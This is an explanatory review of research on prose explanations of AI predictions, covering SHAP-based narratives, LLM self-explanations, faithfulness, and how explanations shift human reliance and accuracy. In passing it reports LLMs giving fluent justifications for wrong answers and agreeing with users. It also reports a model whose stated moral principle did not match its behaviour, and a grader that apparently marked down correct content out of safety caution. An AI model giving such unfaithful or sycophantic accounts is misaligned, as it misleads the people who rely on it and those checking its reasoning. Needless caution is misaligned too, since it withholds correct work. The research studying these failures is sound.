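# Narrative Explanations of AI Predictions and Their Effect on Human Decisions

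## What a narrative explanation is and how its effects are measured

A narrative explanation is ordinary prose, from a sentence to several paragraphs long, that gives reasons for an AI system's prediction. Older explanation methods produce numbers or charts, which few people outside data science can read. Large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on text that can both make predictions and write prose, have made narrative explanations easy to produce. The law also creates demand for them. Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions, for instance about credit or a job, a right to a "clear and meaningful explanation" of the AI's role. Many designers also expect people to make better decisions when they read the reasons, which experiments can test.

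In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), participants see records such as that of a 17-year-old high-school student whose parents both finished high school. The student studies five to ten hours a week, has never failed a class, wants to go to university, drinks very little at weekends and has two absences. The AI's answer, "Pass", appears below the record, and the participant has to choose between pass and fail. Some participants also get several paragraphs of reasons for the AI's answer. These cite the student's clean academic record, wish to study further, study hours and good attendance, and dismiss the moderate family relationships as no real hindrance.

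### Two sources of the text

The LLM in this example wrote a self-explanation, meaning that it made the prediction itself and then gave its own reasons. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, distinguish two kinds of self-explanation by when they are written. A post-hoc explanation follows the answer and justifies it. In chain-of-thought reasoning, the model writes out its steps before it answers, and those steps serve as the explanation.

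An attribution narrative, by contrast, is written by an LLM that had no part in the prediction. A conventional machine-learning model makes the prediction, a feature-attribution method assigns each input a number for its share in that prediction, and the LLM turns the numbers into prose. In *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models*, Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2023) built narratives of this type from feature attributions and from counterfactual explanations, which identify a change to the inputs that would have altered the prediction.

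Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) describe the procedure for a loan application in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*. Their software ranks the inputs by the size of their contribution and keeps the top three. The LLM then receives a description of the data, an explanation of what the numbers mean, the applicant's details alongside typical values for accepted applicants, the predicted probability and the cut-off for refusal, and instructions on content and style. In one example, the LLM tells the applicant that a 48-month repayment period weighed most heavily against the loan, since approved applicants asked for about 18 months on average, and that the credit history counted in the applicant's favour. Van den Bulck and colleagues call a text a "narrative" only if it connects the inputs to the decision in this way, and call prose that only lists the scores a "description".

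### SHAP, and a table turned into prose

The numbers usually come from SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, derived from a game-theoretic rule for dividing a joint payoff among the players. SHAP starts from a base value, the prediction one would expect before knowing anything about the case. It then divides the distance between the base value and the actual prediction among the inputs:

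prediction = base value + sum of contributions

or, for a model *f* with *M* inputs, f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_M, where φ₀ is the base value.

Take an invented model that estimates a student's chance of passing from three inputs, with a base value of 0.70.

| Input | This student | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Classes failed before | None | +0.15 |
| Parents' education | High school | −0.06 |
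| Absences | 2 | +0.05 |

The prediction is 0.70 + 0.15 − 0.06 + 0.05 = 0.84.

Each input's contribution is the average change in the expected prediction when that input is revealed, taken over all possible orders of the inputs. If the clean record comes first, the expected prediction rises from 0.70 to 0.87, an increase of 0.17. If it comes after the absences, the increase is only 0.13, because good attendance has already raised the expected prediction. The clean record comes before the absences in three of the six possible orders of the three inputs, so its contribution is 0.15 if parents' education shifts the prediction by the same amount wherever it comes. Twenty inputs have more than two quintillion orders, so software either samples them or, for models built from decision trees, uses a shortcut that yields exact values.

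An LLM might turn the table into this:

> The model gives this student an 84% chance of passing, compared with 70% for a typical student. The main reason is that the student has never failed a class. Having parents whose education ended with high school lowers the estimate somewhat. The student's two absences raise it slightly, since someone who attends regularly keeps up with the material.

The final clause gives a reason that is not in the table. SHAP provided only a value for absences, +0.05, so the writer added the reason from general knowledge. *How good is my story?* (2024) treats such additions as assumptions and evaluates them separately, because they can't be checked against the SHAP values.

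Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, stress that an input's contribution has meaning only relative to a reference group of students and a rule for handling inputs treated as unknown. One common rule fills in the unknown inputs with values from the whole reference group, while another uses values typical of students who share the known inputs. The two rules agree in general only if the inputs are independent. SHAP contributions are also not causal effects, except under further assumptions that people rarely state. The −0.06 in the table does not mean that the student's chances would rise by six points if the parents went back to college, though a sentence beginning with "because" is easily read that way.

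### Faithfulness

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what produced the prediction. He and Martens (2026), in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, check an attribution narrative by comparing the text with its SHAP table and counting errors of rank, sign and value. Their example of a bad narrative, also about a student, contains all three. It misreports how often the student goes out (value), describes the negative contribution of weekend drinking as positive (sign), and swaps the importance of going out and of earlier failures (rank). This check measures faithfulness only if the SHAP table is itself faithful to the model. According to *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), errors in the prose matter more than errors in the table would, because readers prefer the prose.

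A self-explanation comes with no such table. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) gives several reasons to doubt that it describes the source of the answer. An LLM has no access to the process that generated its output, and it produces the reasons in the same way as it produced the answer. Asking for reasons can also change the answer, which makes the decision and its explanation hard to separate. And LLMs can write coherent justifications for wrong answers, partly because they tend to agree with the user. In the student example, the explanation cannot have produced the verdict "Pass", because the prompt told the model to give its verdict first. Chain-of-thought text comes before the answer and can influence it, although it may still omit something that mattered.

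*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a model's stated reason did not match its behavior. The researchers gave GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which a car kills four men if it stays on course and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 stayed on course and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved, although anyone relying on that principle would have predicted that it would stay on course again. Mayne and colleagues define a faithful explanation as one that helps an observer predict what the model will do with related inputs. By that standard, they argue that self-explanations can provide real information about a model, so unfaithfulness is a risk to test for in each system rather than assume in all of them.

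Readers cannot easily notice the problem. They can judge an explanation's plausibility, which Herrewijnen and colleagues define as how convincing it is or how well it matches human reasoning. A participant with the student's record can confirm that there were two absences, but cannot tell from it whether those absences affected the prediction. Faithfulness also differs from correctness, since an explanation can faithfully describe poor reasoning that led to a wrong answer.

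### What the studies measure

Suppose a person makes 20 pass-or-fail decisions with an AI that is right on 15 and wrong on 5. The person follows the AI on 12 of the 15 it gets right and 2 of the 5 it gets wrong.

| Measure | Definition | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of final answers that are right | 15 of 20, or 75% |
| Reliance | Share of final answers that match the AI's | 14 of 20, or 70% |
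| Over-reliance | Share of the AI's wrong answers that the person follows | 2 of 5, or 40% |
| Error recovery | Share of the AI's wrong answers on which the person is right | 3 of 5, or 60% |
| Discernment | Reliance when the AI is right minus reliance when it is wrong | 80% − 40% = 40 points |

Over-reliance and error recovery always add up to 100% when there are two options, but they can add up to less when there are ten possible diagnoses, because a physician can reject the AI's wrong diagnosis and pick another wrong one. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) calls error recovery "corrective overriding". Accuracy counts all mistakes equally, so when some mistakes are worse than others, researchers can score each decision by its value instead. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) does this for biopsies. A biopsy scores 1 if it finds disease and 0 if it was needless,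 and not doing one scores somewhere in between.

Definitions vary from study to study. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments, 20 of which used a two-step design: people answer, see the AI's advice, and may then revise. This design comes from research on human advice, in which a "judge" hears an "advisor" and decides what to do with the advice (*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI*, 2025). It allows finer measures, such as the share of initial errors that people correct by switching to correct advice and the share of initially right answers that they keep against wrong advice. Raees and Papangelis calculate over-reliance as the number of right answers that people abandoned because of the AI, divided by the number of cases in which the person and the AI initially disagreed. A figure calculated this way is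 not comparable with the 40% in the table.

In a one-step design, people see the advice from the start, as in the student example, so "reliance" means only that their answer agrees with the AI's. The person might have answered "pass" anyway. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that even with two steps, nobody can infer reliance when the first answer already matched the AI's. This problem matters less when comparing randomly formed groups, because chance agreement should be about equally common in both. A difference in reliance between them therefore still reflects what the researchers changed.

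Calibration is how closely a person's confidence tracks whether they are right. Marusich and colleagues ask participants to rate their confidence from 1 to 7 after each choice, then examine how strongly accuracy rises with the rating. Someone who gives a 6 to both right and wrong answers is poorly calibrated, however accurate they are.

Measured response time depends on when timing starts. Marusich and colleagues display the narrative word by word and start timing only once the whole text has appeared. Participants may have read much of it by then, so this measure can understate how much longer the entire decision takes with a narrative.

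Self-rated trust is an attitude, measured by questionnaire, while reliance is behaviour. Raees and Papangelis warn against inferring one from the other, because a person may distrust a system and still have to use it, or trust it highly because it happens to agree with them.

Simulatability is how well a person can predict the model's output, rather than the student's actual result. The prediction can be for a given case (forward simulation) or after a change to the inputs (counterfactual simulation), such as whether the model would still answer "pass" if the student had ten absences. In the human tests of *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), the researchers balanced the cases by whether the model was right, so that participants could not succeed by guessing the true answer. The usual score is the gain in prediction accuracy from the explanation. If readers predict 70% of the model's answers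 without it and 79% with it, the gain is 9 points. Mayne and colleagues divide this gain by the room for improvement, here 30 points, to get 30%. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) notes that one can regard simulatability as a special case of faithfulness in which humans or LLM judges make the predictions. High simulatability does not guarantee good decisions, because a person might predict every answer the AI will give without knowing which ones are wrong.

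### Which comparison answers which question

Comparing people who decide unaided with people who see only the AI's prediction shows the effect of the prediction, and comparing that second group with people who also see a narrative shows the effect of the narrative. A study that compares only unaided people with people who see both cannot separate the two effects, because the prediction alone, such as "Pass", might account for the entire difference.

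The prediction has to stay the same for the comparison to isolate the effect of the text. Keeping it the same takes some work with self-explanations, because rewording the request can change the prediction. Marusich and colleagues used only cases on which all their explanation prompts had led to the same prediction.

Guo and colleagues formally define the behavioural value of an explanation as the causal effect, on the quality of decisions, of showing it to people who already have the case and the prediction. They also prove that this value is zero for an ideal reasoner. An explanation that software computes from the case and the prediction cannot contain information about the outcome that those two lack. Any benefit must therefore come from helping people use information they already have but would otherwise miss, so a narrative can help only where they would miss enough to matter.

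Additional experimental conditions help isolate the cause of an effect. To measure what an attribution narrative adds to the numbers, researchers can show one group the SHAP table and another the table plus the narrative. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) call for this comparison because the narrative restates the SHAP values, so a group given only the narrative would still receive the numbers. They also use a placebo explanation, text that looks like an explanation but carries no information about the case at hand. If the placebo makes people as confident as real reasons do, the content of those reasons did not cause their confidence.

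## How changes in reliance become changes in accuracy

A person who decides with an AI's help can reach the right answer by following a correct prediction, or by rejecting a wrong one and choosing the right answer instead. The person's accuracy is therefore

A = p·c + (1 − p)·e

where p is the AI's accuracy, c is the share of its correct predictions that the person follows, and e is error recovery. In the earlier example of 20 pass-or-fail decisions, p = 15/20 = 0.75, c = 12/15 = 0.8 and e = 3/5 = 0.6, so A = 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.75.

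A narrative that leaves the prediction unchanged cannot alter p, so it can affect accuracy only through c and e. Few studies of trust or confidence reveal c or e, so there is reason to measure error recovery directly, as *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) recommends.

### When reliance rises on every prediction

With only two options, rejecting a wrong answer means giving the right one, so e = 1 − w, where w is over-reliance, and

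A = p·c + (1 − p)(1 − w)

Now suppose that a narrative makes every prediction more convincing, right or wrong, so that c and w both rise by d. The person gains p·d from the correct predictions and loses (1 − p)·d on the wrong ones:

change in accuracy = p·d − (1 − p)·d = d(2p − 1)

Suppose an AI is right 70% of the time, which is realistic given that the LLM Marusich and colleagues used was right on 67% to 76% of the cases they sampled. If narratives raise reliance by six percentage points on correct and wrong predictions alike, then in 100 decisions a person follows 4.2 more of the 70 correct predictions and 1.8 more of the 30 wrong ones. Accuracy rises by 2.4 points, although the person is no better at spotting errors. If the AI were right 50% of the time, the same narratives would not change accuracy, and at 40% they would lower it by 1.2 points. Raees and Papangelis call this sort of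 behaviour compliance and do not count it as appropriate reliance, even when it improves accuracy.

Reliance may also rise by different amounts on correct and wrong predictions. Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, ran a pilot in which 121 people decided whether to lend money. Showing them the expected profit or loss from each choice seemed to increase their reliance most where the AI was wrong. If reliance rises by d₁ on correct predictions and by d₂ on wrong ones, accuracy improves only when p·d₁ is greater than (1 − p)·d₂, or

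d₂ / d₁ < p / (1 − p)

The AI in the pilot was right on 8 of 12 loans, so over-reliance could have risen up to twice as fast as correct reliance before accuracy fell. The break-even point moves a long way with the AI's accuracy:

| AI accuracy | Change in accuracy if reliance rises 6 points on all predictions | Rise in over-reliance that cancels a 6-point rise on correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
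| 90% | +4.8 points | 54 points |
| 70% | +2.4 points | 14 points |
| 50% | 0 | 6 points |
| 40% | −1.2 points | 4 points |

With a good AI, a narrative can raise people's accuracy even if it makes them worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones. For example, if the AI is right 70% of the time (p = 0.7) and reliance rises by 6 points on correct predictions and 10 points on wrong ones, discernment falls by 4 points but accuracy rises by 1.2 points.

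A larger rise on wrong predictions does not show that the narratives for them were especially persuasive. People with some skill at a task already agree with most of the AI's correct predictions, which leaves more room for reliance to grow on the wrong ones. Let h be the person's accuracy without help, and suppose that the narrative makes the person give way in an extra share s of all disagreements, regardless of who is right. The person gains wherever only the AI was right and loses wherever only the person was. Since the cases that both get right count equally towards p and h, the difference between these gains and losses is p − h, and

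change in accuracy = s(p − h)

With p = 0.7, h = 0.6 and s = 0.2, accuracy rises by 2 points. If the person's errors are independent of the AI's, reliance rises by 8 points on correct predictions and 12 on wrong ones. A more skilled person, with h = 0.8, would lose 2 points by deferring to the same AI just as often. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion using signal detection theory, which treats the ability to tell good advice from bad separately from the general tendency to accept advice. Accepting more advice helps when the AI is more accurate than the person and can hurt when it is less accurate.

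The s(p − h) result holds for any number of options, but d(2p − 1) holds only for two. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives an example with 1,000 possible labels for an image. The AI is right only 10% of the time, but two people, Avery and Blake, can always tell when it is right, and otherwise label the image themselves. Alone, Avery is 80% accurate and Blake is 50% accurate. Neither follows a wrong prediction, so over-reliance is zero for both, yet Avery ends at 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82% and Blake at 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 55%. Their error recovery differs because rejecting a wrong label still leaves 999 others to choose from.

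### Beating the AI requires discernment

Someone who follows every prediction is exactly as accurate as the AI. To do better, a person has to override the AI and be right in more of those cases than the AI would have been. The person in the 20-decision example overrode the AI six times, three correctly and three wrongly, and so matched its 75% accuracy.

For two options, accuracy can be rewritten in terms of overall reliance, R, and discernment, D (which is c − w):

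A = (1 − p) + (2p − 1)·R + 2p(1 − p)·D

In the example, R = 0.7 and D = 0.4, which again gives 0.25 + 0.35 + 0.15 = 0.75. When discernment is zero, the last term disappears. If the AI beats chance, accuracy then rises with reliance to a maximum of p. At any fixed level of reliance, only discernment can raise accuracy. A narrative must therefore help readers tell right predictions from wrong ones to improve accuracy more than greater reliance alone would.

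*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2023) derives the expected accuracy of someone with zero discernment, who cannot tell the AI's correct predictions from its wrong ones, and the best and worst accuracy possible at each level of reliance. Suppose the AI is right on 7 of 10 cases and a person follows it on 7. If those are the 7 correct ones, the person gets everything right. If they include all 3 wrong ones, every override is a mistake and accuracy is 40%. Someone with zero discernment would score 58% on average. With this AI, the best and worst scores are 60 points apart at any level of reliance from 30% to 70%. The gap narrows outside that range, and at 90% reliance the possible scores run from 60% to 80%. Someone who follows this AI on fewer than 40% of cases cannot beat it, however well they choose.

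Two explanations can have the same effect on accuracy but very different effects on behaviour, so an experiment that reports only accuracy can miss the difference. Schoeffer and colleagues imagine two kinds of explanation that each raise the accuracy of people's decisions from 50% to 60% when they use an AI that is 70% accurate. The first reduces the share of AI predictions that people follow from 50% to 30%, and all the predictions they still follow are correct. The second raises that share from 50% to 90%, but all the predictions people still reject are correct, so every override is a mistake.

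In small samples, people can also beat the AI by luck. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate that a person who can't tell correct predictions from wrong ones, and who follows 7 of 10 predictions from a 70%-accurate AI, will still beat it 18% of the time.

When some mistakes are more serious than others, a change in how people decide can matter even if their accuracy stays the same. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), participants had similar accuracy across several designs, but those who received a recommendation from the AI needed less evidence before they confirmed a suspect.

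### Relying too much, or on the wrong cases

Researchers often call reliance appropriate when people follow the AI where it is right and reject it where it is wrong. Fok and Weld object that this definition makes appropriateness depend on luck. Two identical loan applications may receive the same advice, but one borrower repays and the other defaults. By the usual definition, a lender who took the advice both times relied appropriately once and inappropriately once. Fok and Weld prefer to ask whether the lender had reason to expect the AI's judgement to be better than their own.

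*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) counts reliance only where the person and the AI disagree. It compares people with an ideal chooser who sees the case and both answers, knows how often each is right in similar cases, and picks the one more likely to be right.

Suppose that a person and an AI judge 100 cases. They agree on 60 and are both right on 50 of those. On the 40 where they disagree, the AI is right on 25 and the person on 15. Twelve of these disagreements are of a recognisable type on which the person is usually right (9 of the 12). The AI is right on 22 of the other 28. An ideal chooser would follow the person on the 12 and the AI on the 28. The person instead follows the AI on 34 of the 40 disagreements and gets 74 of the 100 cases right.

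| Decision-maker | Right answers per 100 |
|---|---|
| Always follows the AI (the baseline) | 75 |
| Ideal chooser (the benchmark) | 81 |
| Ideal chooser who must follow the AI on 34 disagreements | 78 |
| Actual person | 74 |

The person scores 7 points below the benchmark. They lose 3 of those points (81 − 78) by following the AI too often, which Guo, Wu and colleagues call reliance loss. They lose the other 4 (78 − 74) by following it on the wrong cases, which is called discrimination loss. Guo, Wu and colleagues divide each loss by the 6 points between the baseline and the benchmark, the most that combining the two sets of answers could add.

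Guo, Wu and colleagues used this distinction to reinterpret an earlier experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered questions from a law-school admission test with an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations brought no clear improvement, and Bansal's team suspected over-reliance. The reanalysis found that people did rely on the AI more than was ideal, but that this reduced their accuracy very little. Nearly all the loss was discrimination loss, so teaching people to trust the AI less would hardly have helped. In another reanalysed experiment, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal chooser gained little by consulting both. That experiment could hardly have shown people and AI together doing better than the AI alone.

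### Can the reader check the answer?

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation helps people decide better to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's answer. In their main example, an AI reports that a maze has a way out. Without an explanation, a person must either trust the AI or solve the maze. If the AI draws the path, the person can trace it in seconds and solve the maze themselves only if the path fails. Many problems in computer science are similar, in that a solution takes very long to find but is quick to check.

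Most explanations instead describe how the AI reached its answer, and Fok and Weld argue that this can fail in two ways. The AI may give a credible reason for a wrong answer, so the reader doesn't notice the error. It may also give a bad reason for a right answer. The reader may then reject the answer, and has to solve the problem from scratch either way. On this view, faithfulness matters little, at least for a single decision, because a justification the AI made up afterwards still helps if the reader can use it to confirm the answer.

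To support their argument, Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier experiments and mark whether the explanation allowed verification and whether people with the AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. People with the AI did so in all five cases that allowed verification, but in only three of the other 24, and in those three they did as well with only the AI's predictions and confidence scores. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations allowed verification, after the results were known. In their list, written rationales helped with trivia questions but failed with stock prices, so whether an explanation is in prose does not by itself determine whether it succeeds.

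Verifiability is a matter of degree and depends on the question as well as the explanation. A broken path in the maze does not prove that there is no way out. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, one path helps little, and Fok and Weld expect that people would need to see the shortest path to each. Some answers cannot be checked at the time of the decision. For instance, a student's record does not settle whether the student will pass. This argument implies that narratives about such predictions should do little for discernment.

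People may not check an AI's answer, because checking takes time. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested this in five maze studies with 731 participants. On easy mazes, people followed the AI's mistakes about as often with an explanation as without one. As the mazes got harder, explanations began to reduce over-reliance, especially when they were easier to read. Over-reliance also fell when correct answers paid more. People seem to check when checking takes much less effort than solving the problem themselves and a correct answer is worth that effort. They may not use several paragraphs of explanation to check a prediction about a 12-line student record, because the explanation takes longer to read than the record.

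An aid can make checking faster without making it more accurate. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI-generated answers against a document. Some also saw passages retrieved from the document as evidence, and others saw an LLM's explanation arguing for the answer. Both aids made checking faster, but the LLM explanations led people to accept more of the answers and miss more of the wrong ones. Retrieved passages were a good compromise between speed and accuracy on simple questions, but people may have been more accurate on complex ones with the full document alone.

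A display designed to help people verify an AI's answer may still not help them catch its mistakes. Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024), in *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*, showed 69 physicians chest X-rays with an AI's diagnosis, sometimes alongside four confirmed examples of the condition the AI named. When the AI was right, physicians were right 69% of the time with the examples and 64% with the diagnosis alone. When the AI was wrong, physicians were right 27% of the time either way. The margins of error exceed ten points, so the study could have missed a useful effect.

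Requiring an AI to produce output that can be checked can also lower p. In *The Price of an Explanation* (2026), an LLM solved 93 of 120 tasks when it only had to give answers, and 68 when it had to produce a program that could be verified. A reader who caught every failed program would still have to solve 25 of the remaining 52 tasks unaided to match someone who accepted every answer the LLM gave without a program.

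The other objection, which Guo, Ustun and Hullman raise directly against Fok and Weld, is that people may learn something from reasons they cannot check. An explanation can be useful without revealing the answer, for example by showing that the model is unreliable on this sort of case, which gives readers reason to rely on their own knowledge. Fok and Weld concede something similar with their example of an AI that diagnoses lung cancer and highlights a spot outside the lung. A physician who sees the highlight still does not know whether the patient has cancer, but has good reason to distrust the diagnosis.

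The hotel-review experiment, which Guo, Ustun and Hullman also reanalysed, gives the objection only weak support. Compared with the prediction alone, highlighting the words that had influenced the AI raised accuracy by 10 points, and showing similar reviews raised it by 8, though neither let people verify whether a review was fake. But highlighting random words, a placebo explanation, raised accuracy by 7 points, most likely because the highlights led people to follow an AI that was much better at the task than they were. The real highlights beat the random ones by only 3 points, with overlapping margins of error, so the experiment is weak evidence that people learned from them.

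The objection is correct in principle, since a reader can become better at telling right predictions from wrong ones without being able to verify the answer. But this happens only if the reasons look different, in a way the reader can recognise, when the prediction is wrong. The reader can see that the highlight on the lung scan is misplaced, but gets no such sign of error from an LLM narrative that justifies wrong answers as fluently as right ones.

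## Ratings, tests of understanding and simulated readers

Researchers studying attribution narratives have mostly graded the text, asked people what they think of it, or tested whether it helps readers understand the model, rather than measured how it affects decisions. Early results favour narratives on all three measures.

### Grading the text

In *Explingo*, Zytek, Pido and colleagues (2024) used OpenAI's GPT-4o both to write attribution narratives and to grade them. Their Narrator turns the largest SHAP values into prose, much as the software of Van den Bulck and colleagues does, but it also receives a few sample narratives in the style the user wants. For a house with 2,090 square feet of living space and a SHAP value of +16,382 for that input, it might write that the living space raises the predicted price by about $16,400.

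Their Grader then compares the narrative with the SHAP values and scores it for accuracy (whether the values and directions are right), completeness (whether anything is missing) and fluency (how closely the style matches the samples). A formula based on word count gives the conciseness score. Each score is out of 4, for a maximum total of 16. Without samples, the narratives got full marks for accuracy and completeness but only 0.85 for conciseness, and 11.3 overall. The best mix of samples, one written by hand and three generated by software, raised the total to 15.0, although accuracy fell to 3.8. Writing and grading a narrative cost less than half a cent.

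The Grader is less reliable than these decimals suggest. It agreed with human markers on 96% of the 50 test narratives for accuracy and 96% of the 50 for completeness, but Zytek and colleagues had rewritten its instructions until agreement on those same narratives passed 95%. It made odd mistakes on other material. It failed a sentence that correctly said a mushroom's lack of odour made the model more likely to call it poisonous, perhaps because the Grader's safety training had made it cautious about such advice. It also gave a whole set of narratives about malware in PDF files zero for accuracy. These narratives called some files "larger", and the Grader probably marked them down because it had no typical sizes for comparison.

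Newer systems correct narratives as well as grading them. He and Martens check each narrative against the SHAP table and send any errors back to the LLM that wrote it to fix. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best of five LLMs, three rounds of this cut the number of unfaithful narratives by 90%. Reasons that the LLM adds from general knowledge are still hard to grade. *How good is my story?* tried perplexity, a measure of how poorly an LLM predicts a text, but according to He and Martens it did not work on reasons embedded in full paragraphs.

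None of this grading involves readers, so a high score means that the prose matches the table and reads well, but doesn't measure whether anyone learns from it.

### What readers think and what they understand

Martens and colleagues tested their narratives, which they call XAIstories, in four surveys of readers. In one, 66 lay people each read two narratives based on SHAP values and said whether each gave a convincing interpretation of the model's prediction. They answered yes 93.2% of the time. In a similar survey, 36 data scientists answered yes 77.8% of the time. Five data scientists objected that the narratives made assumptions that were not necessarily correct.

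The 93% is weaker evidence than it looks. Respondents had no other text for comparison, so the figure does not show that they found narratives more convincing than an alternative. The lay respondents, unlike the data scientists, did not see the SHAP values, so they could not judge faithfulness. Before showing the narrative about a student who the model predicted would fail mathematics, the survey also told respondents that the student had failed. Readers can miss errors in such conditions. In one sample narrative in the article, a loan applicant lives in their own house, although the record above it lists the housing as rented.

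Another survey, of 82 people, did include a comparison. Respondents saw photographs that an image classifier had mislabelled, such as a lighthouse labelled as a missile, and wrote two lines on what might have gone wrong. They then read a narrative that an LLM had written from a counterfactual explanation. For the lighthouse, the explanation was that blurring a cloud changed the classifier's answer. The LLM's narrative was at least as convincing as their own for 75.4% of respondents. When the LLM wrote without the counterfactual, the figure was still 66.8%, so most of the narratives' appeal did not depend on information about what had influenced the classifier.

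The best evidence for narratives comes from the survey that tested understanding. Sixty-eight people took the role of a bank employee and answered four questions about a model that assesses loan applicants. They answered each question once with a narrative and once with a SHAP plot, each time about a different applicant.

| Question | With narrative | With SHAP plot |
|---|---|---|
| Which one-sentence summary explains the model's assessment? | 83.8% right | 33.8% right |
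| How would the decision change if two inputs went up or down? | 64.7% right | 48.5% right |
| Which statement matches the explanation? | 67.6% right | 61.7% right |
| What would you decide about the loan? | 44.1% agreed with the model | 44.1% agreed with the model |

The differences on the first two questions are statistically significant. The 50-point gap on the first is partly due to Martens and colleagues having told the LLM to end every narrative with a summary, which is what readers were then asked to give. The second question is a fairer test because readers had to work out something about the model's behaviour. The 16-point gain on that question is good evidence that prose helps lay people who struggle with a chart.

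Thirty of the 68 respondents made the same decision as the model with each format, so people who could say why the model had turned an applicant down often still decided differently. This measures reliance rather than accuracy, because the survey recorded no right answer for the loan. With only 68 answers per format, it could also have missed a difference of ten points. Both formats were explanations, so the survey did not test what either adds to the prediction alone.

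Respondents also misjudged their own speed. When asked which format was faster, 72.1% chose narratives, but on average they took 10.6% longer with narratives than with plots. That difference was not significant. Martens and colleagues argue that the extra time was worthwhile because people who spent longer on a narrative answered more accurately. But the estimated gain per second was almost the same for plots (0.00061) as for narratives (0.00059), although the estimate for plots was less certain, so this result doesn't show an advantage for narratives.

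### Can readers predict the model?

The question about changing two inputs was a small test of counterfactual simulatability. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* describes a larger test that used self-explanations. The researchers showed 28 volunteers a yes-or-no question and the answer given by a "robot", which was in fact GPT-4. The volunteers then guessed the robot's answer to a slightly different question. For example, the question might change from whether a cheetah could outrun a car to whether it could outrun a sports car. They guessed first without GPT-4's explanation of its original answer and then with it, and rated their confidence each time.

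The volunteers' accuracy barely rose, from 0.614 to 0.634, while their confidence rose sharply, from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. The gain in accuracy is about 14 more correct guesses in 700, which could easily be chance. No group looked at the same question twice without an explanation, so some of the rise in confidence may come from the second look.

The volunteers' notes on how they made their guesses help to explain why. Explanations helped when they stated a rule that also covered the new question. One volunteer read that certain programmes provide free or cheaper school lunches to eligible students, and inferred how the robot would answer about lunches guaranteed to everyone. When the new question hardly differed from the old one, volunteers were mostly right without help. Where only a word such as "all" or "some" had changed, they guessed 82% correctly without an explanation and 84% with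 one. When the new question overturned an assumption behind the old one, they guessed 36% correctly without an explanation and 40% with one, both worse than a coin toss. In these cases, the explanation had often left out the condition that changed.

Explanations could also mislead. In one case, the robot's explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a volunteer took this to mean that the robot would call police work dangerous. The researchers cite this as an example of a persuasive detail that turns a right guess into a wrong one.

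The tests differed in ways that help explain why the gain was 2 points here and 16 points in the loan survey. The loan survey's narratives, drawn from SHAP values, listed inputs and the direction in which each pushed the prediction, which is nearly the answer to a question about changing those inputs. The survey also compared the narratives with a chart that few lay people could read. Here, GPT-4's reasons concerned a single question about the world, and the volunteers could already use common sense and the robot's first answer.

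### Does a story add anything to plain prose?

In all these studies, the narrative differs from its alternative in several ways at once, including wording, length and which facts it mentions. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate the effect of storytelling. Their software wrote two texts from the same list of facts about a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. The direct text stated the relationships between variables, while the story conveyed the same facts through a fictional character's goal and a sequence of events. The two texts differed in length by at most 10%.

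In September 2026, 240 people, half with each version, answered six questions about two graphs, one on private tutoring and one on interest rates. In the main analysis, the odds of a correct answer were 1.55 times as high with the story (95% confidence interval 0.34 to 7.10, p = 0.572). This interval is so wide that the data are consistent with the story cutting the odds by two thirds or multiplying them by seven. A supplementary analysis of the same answers gave a ratio of 1.89 (interval 1.02 to 3.48, p = 0.042). Deng and colleagues had named the first analysis as the only confirmatory one, so the second result is at most suggestive.

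Any benefit appeared mainly on questions about which variables to hold constant. For example, tutoring affects test scores partly by changing how much students sleep, so comparing only students who sleep the same amount misses part of its effect. A story that follows one student through the week may make this easier to see. Readers of the story also felt more present in the situation, and this effect was clearer than any effect on accuracy.

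Deng and colleagues then let 24 other people move freely between the graph and both texts. They usually started with the graph and turned to a text when they were unsure about something specific. They used the direct text to confirm the direction of an effect and the story to understand an unfamiliar process. The research concerns causal graphs rather than AI predictions, but it gives little reason to expect that characters and plot will improve on clear prose with the same facts.

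### Wrong reasons for right answers

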